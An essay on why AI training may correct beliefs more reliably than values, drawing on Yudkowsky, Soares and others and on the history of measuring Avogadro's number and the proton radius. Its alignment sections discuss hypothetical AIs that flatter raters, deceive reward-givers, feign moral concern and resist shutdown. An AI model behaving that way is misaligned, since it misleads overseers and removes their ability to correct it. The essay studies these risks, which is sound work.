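# Why a false world model cannot pass every independent measurement

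## The argument: many checks on beliefs, few on values

AI alignment is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Developers train a modern system by running it on a huge number of tasks, scoring what it does, and adjusting its internal numbers to improve the scores. Several writers on alignment argue that this process corrects a system's beliefs much more dependably than its values. A false belief about the world causes errors in many unrelated tasks, so a system that does well on one task despite the belief will probably fail another because of it. A wrong value doesn't cause such widespread errors, and the main check on it is the judgement of the people and models who score the system, who tend to make the same mistakes as one another.

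If that is right, an AI could become steadily more accurate about the world while staying wrong about what to aim at, and more training of the same kind would not help. The argument relies on an older idea, that several unrelated checks catch errors a single check would miss. Philosophers of science call the use of such checks multiple determination. The argument is only as strong as the claim that the checks are unrelated.

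A learner's *world model* is whatever it represents, explicitly or implicitly, about how its surroundings work and what follows from each action. A *channel* is one route for checking a belief or a value, such as an instrument, a task, a test or a group of raters, where a *rater* is a person or model that judges which of an AI's outputs is better. Channels are *independent* when their errors have no common cause, so that a failure in one makes a failure in another no likelier. In these terms the argument has four premises:

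1. There is one world, and the same facts lie behind everything a learner observes and everything that follows from its actions.
2. Many channels report on those facts, and most of them have little to do with one another.
3. A true world model passes all the channels at once. A false one passes only if something hides the error separately in each.
4. *Value feedback*, meaning the ratings, comparisons, written rules and user reactions that developers use to train or judge what an AI aims at, has no such set of independent channels.

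Training should therefore push beliefs towards the truth through many different checks, but a mistaken value can survive any amount of training if the sources of feedback on values share the mistake.

A model that puts the density of steel at 6 tonnes per cubic metre, when the real figure is a little under 8, will predict too low a reading for a beam's weight. It will also predict that a steel hull floats higher than it does and that a crane can lift more girders than it can. The model could keep the false figure and still predict the beam's reading correctly if it also had a false belief about scales. But to get the hull right it would need another false belief, about water, and beliefs about water face many other checks. *Redundancy* means having several channels on one matter, so that one can catch an error another misses. *Gaming a checker* means getting a pass from one channel without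 having the property it is meant to test, and that pass does not carry over to the next channel.

The premises cover only facts that some channel reaches. A false belief can last forever if it changes no predictions and spoils no plans, which is consistent with the argument.

Raters enjoy flattery, so they give higher scores to a chatbot that has picked up the habit. Developers often use those scores to train a *reward model*, a second model that predicts the score a rater would give and is then used to train the chatbot. The reward model will also score flattery higher, and users who press a thumbs-up button may favor it too. If all three channels favor flattery, they do so for the same reason, which is that people enjoy it. This is a *shared error*, a mistake that several channels make because of a common cause, assumption or bias.

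### Where the argument comes from

Eliezer Yudkowsky made both halves of this argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, available on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Point 21 begins with beliefs. He argues that questions such as what the environment is like, or which outputs will have which effects, have one answer or a narrow family of answers, and that even a simple training process pushes a learner towards it. When a belief is wrong, in his phrase, "reality hits back". The prediction fails, the loss (the number that measures failure) rises, and gradient descent, which adjusts the network to reduce the loss, changes whatever produced the mistake. It also corrects bad methods of forming beliefs, because they too produce bad predictions.

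On his account, goals have no single answer of this kind. A utility function gives every outcome a number for how much an agent wants it. There are endlessly many such functions, and many are stable, meaning that an agent with one would choose on reflection to keep it. An agent can therefore do what its trainers want in every case they test but want something quite different in the cases they leave out, and nothing in the environment penalises the difference.

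In point 20, Yudkowsky writes that raters' errors are "regular, compactly describable, predictable". Because they are regular, they don't average out over many thousands of ratings as random errors would, and a learner that fits the ratings closely will also fit the errors. He adds that the best predictive account of human answers has to include the mistakes, so a learner that gets better at predicting raters also gets better at predicting their mistakes.

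People often conflate these two points, but they would call for different remedies. Raters who made no errors would resolve point 20 but not point 21, because perfect marks on the tested cases still do not determine what the system will want in other cases.

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares, then Yudkowsky's colleague, argues that many different training scenarios teach an AI the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully. In his view, a simple logical structure underlies those lessons, much as arithmetic underlies what happens when people pool and divide their apples. Good capabilities therefore form something like a well that learners slide into from many starting points. The only thing the well leaves open is the system's goal, and he sees no comparably strong pull on that.

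Soares imagines a company whose training seems to go smoothly. Its AI pursues objectives that the operators describe in English, lets certain characters remove it from a game, refrains from strip-mining in Minecraft and answers moral dilemmas correctly. The operators have also trained it out of wishful thinking, specifically convincing itself that bad situations are unlikely. Then its abilities grow far beyond anything in its training. Soares predicts that the lesson against wishful thinking will carry over and the lesson about accepting shutdown will not. Because the same team taught both lessons with similar methods, the example states the argument more clearly than most. Wishful thinking continues to spoil plans in new settings, whether or not anyone is watching, whereas a reluctance to be shut down doesn't interfere with anything the system is trying to do and, if anything, helps.

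More recent defenders have added an account of how a capable system corrects its own beliefs after training ends. Suppose that, by an accident of the training data, answers to problems about logarithms nearly always began with the digit 2. The model learns a sound general method for computing logarithms, but also a habit of changing the first digit to 2. The natural logarithm of 50 is about 3.91, and the habit turns it into 2.91. Since 50 is 5 times 10, its logarithm should equal the logarithm of 5 plus the logarithm of 10. With the habit, these come out as 2.61 and 2.30, which add up to 4.91, so the results are inconsistent even though the same habit was applied to all of them. If nobody notices the inconsistency, a program that uses the number may give absurd results, say for how a suspension bridge moves in a storm. A competent model trying to make the program work will then find the fault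 and drop the habit without needing a trainer to intervene.

The parallel case for values begins with the same sort of accident. Developers try to teach a model to be kind, but their data gives slightly higher marks to responses that make people dependent on it, and the model ends up wanting some of both. Later it notices the second desire. No sum fails to add up and no bridge falls down. Whether it tries to get rid of the desire depends on what else it wants, and its other desires came out of the same training. It might happen to want whatever its trainers would have wanted, which would fix the problem, but then that desire needed to arrive intact in the first place. (Some critics reply that training corrects values too, given choices from enough different settings.)

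None of this is experimental evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares both rely on an observed case, human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, and so gave people hunger and sexual desire. When people became clever enough to understand genetic fitness, they did not adopt it as a goal, and they invented contraception. Soares observes that clever people are often keen to make their beliefs more accurate but show no matching wish to replace their enjoyment of food with calculations about reproduction. The comparison is suggestive, but it is only one case, and evolution differs a good deal from the training of a neural network. Steven Byrnes, who is sympathetic to the conclusion, says in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), his review of this debate, that evolution is too unlike the probable training of advanced AI for much detail to transfer. Soares grants that people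 have already seen most of the advance evidence he would expect for his view, so those who doubt it now will probably go on doubting.

### Knowing what people value, and caring about it

The word "values" can obscure the difference between having true beliefs about what human beings value and caring about it. Beliefs about what human beings value are beliefs about the world, since human beings are part of it. An AI cares about what human beings value when those values guide what it does.

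Beliefs about human values face many checks. A model that took people to be indifferent to their children's safety would mispredict novels, court judgments, insurance sales and the layout of playgrounds, so its mistakes would turn up in unrelated places, as the mistakes about steel did. The argument therefore gives some reason to expect that a capable AI will understand what people want. But according to the argument, training may fail to make the AI care about what they want.

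Readers have often confused these, which has led to a long dispute about what the pessimists had predicted. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett accepts that Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleagues never claimed that AIs would fail to understand human values. He argues that they did call an intermediate task hard, which was to write down a function that gives the value of any outcome in a form developers can inspect and use. An AI that understands human values does not necessarily provide this, because it might lie or keep silent. But GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, gave sensible answers to ethical questions and generally followed the intention behind an instruction. Barnett concluded that it was well on the way to providing such a function, at roughly the standard of an average person. He said explicitly that this did not show that GPT-4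 cared about anything.

His case seems fair for the task he describes, and it fits the argument about channels rather well. A model can learn moral common sense from the whole written record, where it meets many checks. This also explains why Soares said in advance that he would not count good answers to moral questions as much evidence either way. Such answers show what a system believes about human morality, but a system that cared nothing for morality and had reason to appear to care could give the same ones.

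Some optimists about alignment start from the fact that people usually find it easier to say what they want than to work out how to get it. Byrnes gives the example that he has no idea how to make a super-plague but firmly believes that nobody should. These optimists infer that if people can give an AI preferences at all, those preferences will cover situations well beyond anything the AI can yet bring about, so its alignment will extend further than its abilities. This is a good reason to think that a system can know what people would want in new situations. Byrnes replies that the argument assumes the system has a motive robust enough to last as its ideas and options change, which is what was in doubt.

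It is also unclear whether an AI's caring has to be exactly right. In *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Joe Carlsmith answers Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with a comparison to image classifiers. These programs do not sort pictures quite as people do, and doctored images that would never trick a person can trick them, yet they may be reliable enough for their work. If today's AI systems behave acceptably because of a tangle of strange drives, he finds it plausible that a similar tangle could produce acceptable behaviour in stronger ones. The argument about channels is that errors in values tend to last, which does not settle how much harm a given error does.

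The claim that beliefs have many checks also needs qualifying, because some beliefs have hardly more than values do. When Byrnes restates the pessimists' case, he says that experiments, self-consistency and Occam's razor (the preference for simpler explanations) prove ideas true or false, and that nothing comparable proves outcomes good or bad. But in the same review he lists macroeconomics, military strategy and running a business alongside moral philosophy as subjects with no outside source of perfect judgement. In chess a program can detect checkmate, and in formal mathematics software can verify a proof, but no comparable check can show whether a government's economic policy worked. Byrnes thinks that people make progress in such subjects anyway, through a trained sense of which ideas hang together. Even so, a belief about the causes of inflation may have only a few checks, all based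 on the same statistics and textbook assumptions. How well training corrects a belief or a value depends on how many independent checks bear on it, and most beliefs about ordinary physical things have many.

### The arithmetic of shared errors

A small calculation shows how much hangs on independence. Suppose that each of *k* channels passes a certain false belief with probability *p*, and that the channels are independent. The chance that all of them pass it is *p* multiplied by itself *k* times:

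$$P(\text{all pass}) = p^k$$

Now let there be a probability *q* that some shared error is present, of a kind that makes every channel pass the false belief. If it is present, all of them pass for certain. If it is absent, which has probability 1 − *q*, they behave independently as before. Adding the two cases gives

$$P(\text{all pass}) = q + (1-q)\,p^k$$

In the table, *p* = 0.2, so each channel alone catches the false belief four times in five. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured *p* or *q* in training a real AI.

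| Channels (*k*) | All pass, no shared error (*q* = 0) | All pass, shared error one time in twenty (*q* = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.088 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.058 |
| 6 | 0.00006 | 0.05 |
| 12 | 0.000000004 | 0.05 |

With no shared error, six mediocre channels let a false belief through about six times in 100,000. With a shared error one time in twenty, they let it through about one time in twenty, and adding six more makes no visible difference because the rate can never fall below *q*. Better channels of the same kind hardly help either. Halving *p* to 0.1 leaves the six-channel rate at 0.05, while cutting *q* to 0.005 reduces it tenfold.

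The gap affects how much anyone should trust a clean record, because the record looks the same whether or not the channels are independent. Suppose that a belief is as likely to be true as false before testing, and that a true belief always passes. After six passes, the chance that it is false is about 1 in 15,600 if the channels are independent, and about 1 in 21 if *q* is 0.05.

The dispute is therefore mostly about the size of *q*. Proponents argue that *q* is tiny for most beliefs about the world, because it is hard to think of a single cause that would distort the readings from a weighing scale, a ship's hull and a crane in the same direction. They think *q* is large for values, because nearly all feedback on values passes through human judgement at some stage.

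Two of the points on Yudkowsky's list fit the formula less well, and both make the problem worse for values. One is a goal that agrees with the intended one on every tested case but differs elsewhere. Such a goal is certain to pass every channel, so *p* is 1, and the chance of passing all of them is also 1, however many there are. The channels may be independent and free of error, but they catch nothing because none of them tests a case where the two goals differ.

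The other concerns what happens when a learner is under pressure to score well. The formula treats a shared error as a matter of luck, but training is a search for whatever scores highest, so if raters have a common weakness, the search will tend to find it. Yudkowsky notes in point 18 that deceiving the people who give the reward is one way to get a high reward. Searches can exploit flaws in factual tests too, but the true answer normally also passes those tests, so a learner loses nothing by getting it right. In tests of values, however, an honest reply may score below a flattering one, and then a system with the right values does worse than one with the wrong values on the checks meant to distinguish them.

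The formula also assumes that a shared error reaches every channel, which is often too pessimistic. Suppose the error affects all six channels in the table's fourth row, and someone adds a seventh that the error doesn't affect and that passes the false belief with the same probability of 0.2. The chance that every channel passes the belief falls from about 0.05 to about 0.01. Six more channels that share the error could not lower it that far. The improvement depends on the seventh channel really having a different origin.

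## Counting molecules by unrelated methods

When philosophers of science want an example of multiple determination, they usually turn to the counting of molecules. Avogadro's number, written *N*, is the number of molecules in a fixed amount of a substance: 2 grams of hydrogen, for instance, or 32 grams of oxygen. In 1900 nobody could see a molecule, and a good many chemists thought that science should do without things nobody could see. The French physicist Jean Perrin compared thirteen estimates of *N* in a book of 1913, which appeared in English as *Atoms* (1916). They came from sources as different as the viscosity of gases, the blue of the sky and the decay of radium, and all thirteen lay between 60 and 75 × 10²². The modern value is 60.2 × 10²². (The values of *N* below leave out the factor of 10²².)

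### Four of the methods

Perrin's own first method starts from the atmosphere. Gravity pulls air molecules down while their motion scatters them, and the balance between the two halves the pressure with every 6 kilometres of height. In a gas of heavier molecules the pressure would halve over a shorter distance, in exact proportion to their weight. Perrin supposed that tiny grains suspended in water behave like a gas of gigantic molecules. If the grains thin out by half every 6 thousandths of a millimetre, which is a billionth of 6 kilometres, then each grain must weigh a billion times as much as an air molecule, after allowing for the upthrust of the water. Anyone who can weigh a grain can therefore weigh a molecule, and *N* follows by division. In symbols,

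$$\ln\frac{n_0}{n} = \frac{N\,V\,(D-d)\,g\,H}{RT}$$

where *n*₀ and *n* are the concentrations of grains at two levels a height *H* apart, *V* is the volume of a grain, *D* and *d* are the densities of grain and liquid, *g* is the strength of gravity, *R* is the constant in the gas laws and *T* is the absolute temperature. Everything except *N* can be measured.

The hard part was making the grains. Perrin dissolved gamboge, a yellow resin, in alcohol, added water to make it come out as tiny spheres, and sorted these by size in a centrifuge. After several months, he had a few tenths of a gram of nearly equal grains from a kilogram of resin. He measured their density and radius in three ways each. To count them, he masked the microscope until he could see no more than five or six at a time, then looked at regular intervals. He counted 13,000 grains at four evenly spaced levels and found concentrations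 in the ratio 100, 47, 22.6 and 12. The law predicts 100, 48, 23 and 11.1.

He and his colleagues then varied the volume of the grains fiftyfold, switched to another resin, and worked at temperatures from −9 to 60 °C. They also tried a glycerine mixture 125 times as viscous as water, in which the grains were lighter than the liquid and gathered at the top. *N* stayed between 65 and 72. The calculation assumes that the gas laws hold for visible grains and that a grain has the same average kinetic energy as a molecule of the surrounding liquid.

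The second method uses Brownian motion, the ceaseless irregular jiggling of small particles in a fluid. In 1905 Albert Einstein worked out from molecular theory how far a particle should wander:

$$\overline{x^2} = \frac{RT}{N}\cdot\frac{t}{3\pi\eta a}$$

The left side is the average squared displacement along one direction in a time *t*, *η* is the viscosity of the liquid, and *a* is the radius of the particle. Gravity and the particle's density no longer appear. The formula still depends on the assumption of equal energies and on Stokes' law for the drag on a moving sphere.

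Klodian Coko writes in *Towards a Mutually Beneficial Integration of History and Philosophy of Science* that early tests by three researchers in three countries failed to confirm the formula, and that Victor Henri, who filmed the particles in Paris in 1908, concluded that it did not apply to them. Perrin trusted his settling experiments and suspected a flaw in Einstein's reasoning. But when he and his students tried the formula on grains of known size, about 3,000 displacements gave 70.5, the same figure as his settling experiments gave at the time. Einstein told him in a 1909 letter, now in the Einstein Papers, that he would have thought such a precise study impossible.

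Radioactive decay involves no suspended grains. Radium throws out alpha particles, each of which becomes an atom of helium. Ernest Rutherford and Hans Geiger counted them electrically: every particle that entered their apparatus jerked the needle of an electrometer, between two and five times a minute, and from this they worked out that a gram of radium by itself emits 3.4 × 10¹⁰ particles a second. Other measurements showed that it produces 39 cubic millimetres of helium a year. The fixed amount of gas that contains *N* molecules fills 22,400 cubic centimetres, and a year has about 31.5 million seconds, so

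$$N = \frac{3.4\times10^{10}\times 3.15\times10^{7}\times 22{,}400}{0.039} \approx 62\times10^{22}$$

Marie Curie and André Debierne got 65 with polonium, and Perrin entered 64 in his table. The assumptions here are that each jerk marks one particle, each particle makes one atom of helium, and the experimenters collected all the gas.

The fourth method needs only a furnace and a way to measure its light. The glow inside a hot closed cavity, called black-body radiation, has a spectrum that depends only on temperature. Max Planck's formula for it contains two unknown constants: *h*, which fixes the size of the packets in which matter exchanges energy with light, and *k*, which is the gas constant for a single molecule, *R*/*N*. The position of the spectrum's peak gives the ratio of *k* to *h*, and the total energy radiated gives *k*⁴/*h*³. Together these measurements fix both constants, and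 *N* is *R*/*k*. Planck obtained 61, though Hendrik Lorentz, also working from black-body theory, obtained 77. The method assumes that energy comes in packets, which in 1913 was a much stranger idea than molecules.

Perrin's thirteen values fall into six groups according to what each method assumes.

| What was measured | *N* (× 10²²) | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Viscosity of gases | 62 | Molecules collide roughly like small hard balls |
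| Grains in a liquid: settling, displacement, rotation, diffusion | 68.3, 68.8, 65, 69 | A grain has the same average energy as a molecule |
| Light scattered by a fluid near its critical point, and by the sky | 75, 60 (?) | Molecules crowd together and thin out at random |
| Spectrum of a hot cavity | 64 | Energy comes in packets |
| Charged spheres in a gas | 68 | Charge comes in equal units |
| Radioactivity: charge carried, helium made, radium lost, energy released | 62.5, 64, 71, 60 | The experimenters counted every alpha particle |

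Perrin himself put the question mark beside the value for the sky. The highest figure is a quarter above the lowest, and the average, 66, is about a tenth too high.

### Why the agreement persuaded people

By 1883, unrelated methods had already given roughly similar estimates of molecular size. In a lecture that year, cited in Merz's (1906) history of nineteenth-century thought, Lord Kelvin estimated the size of a molecule from light, contact electricity, capillary attraction and the kinetic theory of gases. The four estimates agreed only to within a factor of about ten, and skeptics still doubted that molecules existed.

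Perrin's values were much closer together, although each could have been almost anything. Before the settling experiments, nobody could have predicted whether the grains would stay evenly spread, which would have made *N* tiny, or all sink to the bottom, which would have made it enormous. Coko adds that most of the researchers worked at about the same time without knowing one another's results, so they can't have been adjusting their figures to agree. He calls this genetic independence, to distinguish it from independence of theory.

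The agreement also answered the objection that Perrin got his value only because he had assumed that grains obey the gas laws. No single experiment could answer this objection, and counting more grains would not have helped, since every count used the same assumption. But if the assumption had been badly wrong, the settling value would have matched the helium value only by luck. Coko shows that Perrin used the agreement to support the assumptions behind the methods as well as the number itself. Wilhelm Ostwald, a leading chemist who had hoped to base chemistry on energy without atoms, accepted atoms in 1909.

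The philosopher Wesley Salmon gave this reasoning a precise form in *Scientific Explanation and the Causal Structure of the World* (1984). If two diners at the same restaurant fall ill, bad food would explain both illnesses. Once we know that the food was bad, the first diner's illness gives no further reason to expect the second's. Writing *A* and *B* for the two illnesses and *C* for the bad food,

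$$P(A \text{ and } B \mid C) = P(A \mid C)\,P(B \mid C)$$

and the same holds if the food was good, yet the illnesses go together more often than chance would allow, because *C* makes each of them likelier. For Salmon the agreeing values of *N* are like the illnesses, and the common cause is that matter really does consist of molecules in that number. Given the molecules, a slip in counting grains has no bearing on a slip in collecting helium. If there were no molecules, the agreement would be an extraordinary coincidence.

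A rough calculation suggests how unlikely this agreement would be if molecules did not exist. Suppose each method would then give a random figure within a hundredfold range, evenly distributed on a logarithmic scale. Two methods would come within 25 per cent of each other about one time in ten, and all six would agree that closely about once in 650,000. The range is invented, and the calculation treats the six groups in the table as fully independent. It also compares molecules only with pure luck, whereas a careful doubter would look for some other common cause.

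### When a new method adds something

Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, extended the idea well beyond molecules, traced it back to Aristotle, and called it robustness. According to Eronen's *Robustness and Reality*, Wimsatt's procedure is to examine several independent ways of deriving, identifying or measuring something, look for what stays the same across them, find out how far the sameness extends and what it depends on, and explain any failures. The methods can be almost anything, including different senses, instruments, models or experiments. Wimsatt holds that scientists use robustness to tell real things from artefacts of their equipment. His reason is that small probabilities multiply, as in the earlier formula for independent channels. People quote this argument most often, but looking for failures matters at least as much. Henri's film was such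 a failure, and Perrin had to explain it.

Schupbach, in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, thinks that independence is the wrong requirement. He points to the botanist Robert Brown, who in 1827 saw particles from the pollen of one plant, *Clarkia pulchella*, moving about in water. Brown wondered whether the motion was peculiar to that plant, so he tried other pollens, and their particles moved too. He then wondered whether it came from some vital force in living matter, so he tried powdered minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx, and they also moved. These tests were hardly independent. They shared the water, the lighting and the way of suspending the particles, so if one of them had misled Brown, the next would probably have misled him too. Yet each test ruled out the explanation it was meant to check.

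What each test did, on Schupbach's account, was remove a rival explanation. A new method adds something when the favoured hypothesis would explain well why it gives the same result as before, while some surviving rival would explain well why it doesn't. He makes "explain well" exact with a measure of how far a hypothesis *h* explains a result *e*:

$$\mathcal{E}(e,h)=\frac{P(h\mid e)-P(h\mid \neg e)}{P(h\mid e)+P(h\mid \neg e)}$$

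An explanation's score runs from −1 to 1. Suppose only two explanations remain, molecular motion and a vital force, and they are equally likely. Suppose also that stone dust has a 95 per cent chance of moving if molecular motion is right, and a 5 per cent chance if vital force is right. If the dust does move, molecular motion scores 0.9 and vital force −0.9. Another kind of pollen would be equally likely to move under either explanation, so both would score 0 and Brown would have learned nothing about which was right.

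Later investigators ruled out other explanations for Brownian motion. Perrin reports that the motion is as lively at night in the country as on a table shaken by traffic, so vibration isn't the cause. It also persists in liquid that has been sealed inside quartz for thousands of years, so evaporation can't be driving it.

Schupbach's test also helps to sort Perrin's thirteen values. In 1908 some French physicists still thought that electrical forces from ions in the liquid helped to push the grains around. Several more values from emulsions with new grain sizes would have been weak evidence against this idea. The values from black-body radiation and from the helium produced by radium were much stronger evidence, because neither involves a liquid containing ions.

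Schupbach's account counts only the rival explanations that somebody has thought of, so a cause of error that nobody has thought of can survive every test. Independence in Wimsatt's sense, where it is achievable, also guards against these unknown causes. Schupbach's account is probably more useful for choosing the next test, but a long list of eliminated rivals is not by itself evidence that the channels fail separately.

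### Whether Perrin proved that molecules exist

Van Fraassen (2008) argues in *The perils of Perrin, in the hands of philosophers* that it is wrong to describe Perrin's work as proving that molecules exist. Scientists want every important quantity in a theory to be measurable, using the theory's own equations where necessary, and they want different measurements to give the same value. Van Fraassen calls this empirical grounding, and he thinks Perrin provided it for the molecular theory. Newton's followers faced a similar demand when the followers of Descartes complained that mass and force were occult qualities. The Newtonians replied by showing how to calculate masses from lengths and times. The calculation uses Newton's laws, so it could hardly prove those laws to someone who rejected them, but it did connect mass to quantities that experiments could measure.

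The danger of circularity is obvious, so van Fraassen borrows a safeguard from the philosopher Clark Glymour. It must have been possible for the measurements to give results that no single value would fit. Take the gas law *PV* = *RT* with *R* unknown. A gas with pressure 2, volume 3 and temperature 30 gives an *R* of 0.2. A second measurement, with pressure 3, volume 1 and temperature 15, gives 0.2 again. If the second temperature had been 11, no single *R* would have fitted both measurements and the law would have failed. On this interpretation, Perrin did very well at showing that measurements which could have disagreed fitted a single value of *N*.

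Van Fraassen adds that the theory Perrin worked with treated molecules as perfectly hard, perfectly elastic balls. Research on the inside of the atom had already shown this to be false, so scientists could not sensibly have concluded that the theory was true. The sceptics' own theories relied on forms of energy that nobody could observe, so they were not simply refusing to believe in unobservable things. Both sides had to connect their quantities to experiments, and the atomists succeeded.

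Realists, who hold that science can establish the existence of things nobody can see, have replies to this. Eronen argues that we are justified in believing in something to the extent that we can detect, measure, derive or produce it, or explain other things with it, in a variety of independent ways. That justification comes in degrees and can fail. On this view, someone can have good grounds for believing in molecules while being wrong about their shape, which weakens the complaint about hard balls.

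The more direct reply is that the agreement between the radium and resin values of *N*, the number of molecules in a mole, needs an explanation. Calculating *N* from the helium that radium gives off doesn't rely on the kinetic theory's account of resin grains in water, so nothing in the method forces the two values to match. The match would be explained if molecules really exist and both methods count them. Perrin had already considered how to do without molecules. Eliminating *N* from the thirteen equations leaves twelve that contain only observable quantities. One could then use the brightness of a furnace's yellow light to predict how fast grains diffuse in water, and to correct a mistake made at the microscope. But he thought that nobody would have found those equations without the idea of molecules, and he compared removing molecules afterwards to cutting the roots of a plant.

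The reply is most convincing for radium, where experimenters detected the particles one at a time, and less so for the details of the kinetic theory. The argument about channels requires that a badly wrong value of *N* would have shown up as a disagreement somewhere. Van Fraassen's conditions require this as much as any realist's do, so the argument doesn't depend on settling the dispute.

### How independent the methods were

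The thirteen values are not all independent of one another. All four radioactivity values depend on counting alpha particles, so a count 10 per cent too low would lower all four by 10 per cent. The four values from grains depend on the assumption that grains and molecules have the same average energy.

Smith and Seth's *Brownian motion and molecular reality* (2020) is mainly about that assumption. They argue that Perrin measured the energy of his grains admirably but presupposed that the molecules of the liquid had the same energy. Between 1908 and 1913 this became harder to accept, because alpha particles, ionisation and black-body radiation were giving lower values of *N*. The four grain values in Perrin's own table all lie between 65 and 69, which is 8 to 15 per cent above the modern figure. Judged by that figure, he had found grains with about 11 per cent too little energy. Further work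 with the same grains could not have told him whether his measurements were slightly out or the grains really did have less energy than the molecules. Smith and Seth still regard the experiments as a model of measurement guided by theory, but they think the work revealed much less about the molecular world than is usually claimed. In their chapter *Implications for Molecular-Kinetic Theory* (2020), they look for what the results show without the assumption, such as that grains and gases thin out with height in a similar way.

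Some philosophers deny that the thirteen-way comparison mattered much. Mayo (1996), in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge*, instead credits Perrin's detailed experiments on Brownian motion, which she sees as severe tests of the molecular explanation. Coko also discusses Robert Hudson, who argues that Perrin trusted one method, settling, and used it to check the accuracy of the others. Hudson's view has some support, since Perrin believed that settling could be made as precise as anyone liked, and he doubted Einstein's formula before he doubted his own grains. But Perrin also needed agreement with other methods to defend the assumptions behind settling. Settling would also have been a poor standard for the other methods, because it gave Perrin 70.5, which was much further from the true value than Planck's 61.

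One of these comparisons exposed a mistake in Einstein's 1905 doctoral thesis, which had estimated *N* partly from how much dissolved sugar increases the viscosity of water. Jacques Bancelin, who worked with Perrin, measured the same effect with suspended grains and found it 3.9 times as large as Einstein's theory predicted. The Einstein Papers record that Einstein went through his calculation again, found nothing wrong, and asked his collaborator Ludwig Hopf to check it, and Hopf found the error. The corrected theory predicted an effect 2.5 times as large as the original prediction, and Einstein's recalculated value of *N* was 65.6, close to the values from gases and radiation. After more experiments, Bancelin lowered his measurement to 2.9 times the original prediction. If the faulty calculation had happened to match Bancelin's first results, Einstein would have had no reason to check it.

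## Errors that several measurements shared

Perrin's methods agreed because there are molecules to count. But in other cases in physics, several measurements agreed on a wrong figure, sometimes for decades. In each case a false belief passed more than one check, and later work often showed how.

### The radius of the proton

A proton's charge radius describes how far its electric charge spreads out. Before 2010, physicists measured it in two quite different ways, and both gave about 0.88 femtometres (a femtometre is a millionth of a billionth of a metre).

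In electron scattering, experimenters fire electrons at hydrogen and count how many come off at each angle. An electron that swerves sharply has exchanged more momentum, written *Q*, with the proton, and its path depends more on the proton's size. Comparing the counts with those for a pointlike proton gives a number called the electric form factor, which is 1 at *Q* = 0 and falls as *Q* grows:

$$G_E(Q^2) = 1 - \frac{Q^2 r^2}{6} + \frac{Q^4 r^4}{120} - \dots$$

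The radius *r* comes from the slope of the form factor at *Q* = 0. Nobody can measure at that point, so experimenters measure at higher *Q* and extend a curve back to zero. Miller (2026) explains in *The Proton Radius Puzzle* that the form factor's fall is hard to see until *Q*² is about 1 per square femtometre, where the later terms of the series also matter. At that *Q*², a radius of 0.88 femtometres gives a form factor of about 0.876, and a radius of 0.84 gives about 0.887. The difference is only about twice the size of the last term shown, so the radius obtained depends on which curve the analyst fits.

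Hydrogen spectroscopy uses light. The electron in a hydrogen atom can have only certain energies, and the frequency of the light it absorbs gives the gap between two of them. In some levels, called S levels, the electron spends a little of its time inside the proton, where the pull is weaker than a point charge would exert, and this raises the level slightly. In simplified form, the *n*th S level has the energy

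$$E_n \approx -\frac{R}{n^2} + \frac{L}{n^3}, \qquad L \approx 8172 + 1.56\,r^2 \ \text{megahertz}$$

where *R*, the Rydberg constant, sets the overall scale and *r* is in femtometres. Changing *r* from 0.84 to 0.88 changes *L* by only about 0.1 megahertz. Since *R* and *r* are both unknown, physicists need at least two frequencies. They usually took the gap between the first two S levels, called 1S–2S, which one team had measured to 4 parts in 10¹⁵, and paired it with one of several other gaps. Fifteen hydrogen results gave an average of 0.8758 ± 0.0077. The figure after the ± is one standard deviation, and if it is right, the true value should lie within that distance about two times in three.

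In muonic hydrogen, a muon replaces the electron. The muon has the same charge and about 200 times the mass, so it orbits about 200 times closer to the proton. According to Miller, this makes the effect of the proton's size on the energy levels about 8 million times larger. The CREMA collaboration made such atoms at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland by stopping muons in hydrogen gas. About one in a hundred muons stayed in the 2S level for roughly a microsecond. A laser pulse of the right frequency then lifted the atom to the nearby 2P level, from which it dropped to the lowest level and gave off an X-ray.

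The team first tuned the laser to the frequencies predicted from the accepted radius, found no signal, and had to readjust the equipment quickly to look elsewhere. The signal they eventually found, published in 2010, gave a radius of 0.84184 ± 0.00067. In 2013 they refined this to 0.84087 ± 0.00039. CODATA, the committee that recommends values for the constants of physics, was then recommending 0.8775 ± 0.0051, 7.2 standard deviations higher.

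Both older methods used electrons and the new one used muons, so physicists asked whether the proton pulls on the two particles differently. The Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles and their forces, allows only differences that come from their masses. Other physicists suspected that the muon was distorting the proton in some unexpected way, but measurements on muonic helium, where the effect should have been much larger, ruled this out. *Nucleon charge radius measurement with low-energy electron scattering* (2025) discusses another suggestion, that the methods defined the radius differently. The definitions turned out to match.

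If electrons really did respond to a larger proton, better measurements with electrons should have gone on giving 0.88. Miller lists the results from ordinary hydrogen since 2017:

| Year | Gap between levels | Radius (femtometres) |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2S–4P | 0.8335 ± 0.0095 |
| 2018 | 1S–3S | 0.877 ± 0.013 |
| 2019 | 2S–2P | 0.833 ± 0.010 |
| 2020 | 1S–3S | 0.8482 ± 0.0038 |
| 2022 | 2S–8D | 0.8584 ± 0.0051 |
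| 2026 | 2S–6P | 0.8406 ± 0.0015 |
| 2026 | 2S–*n*S | 0.8433 ± 0.0031 |

*Precision spectroscopy of the 2S-nP transitions in atomic hydrogen* (2025) points out that two groups measured the same 1S–3S gap with different laser techniques, and one result favoured the old radius while the other favoured the new. In *Sub-part-per-trillion test of the Standard Model with atomic hydrogen* (2026), Maisenbacher, Wirthl and colleagues crossed a beam of very cold hydrogen with laser light and obtained the most precise value in the table. Their radius agrees with the muonic one and lies 5.5 standard deviations from the value CODATA recommended in 2014. They then used the muonic radius to predict the frequency they had measured, and the prediction matched to 0.7 parts in a trillion.

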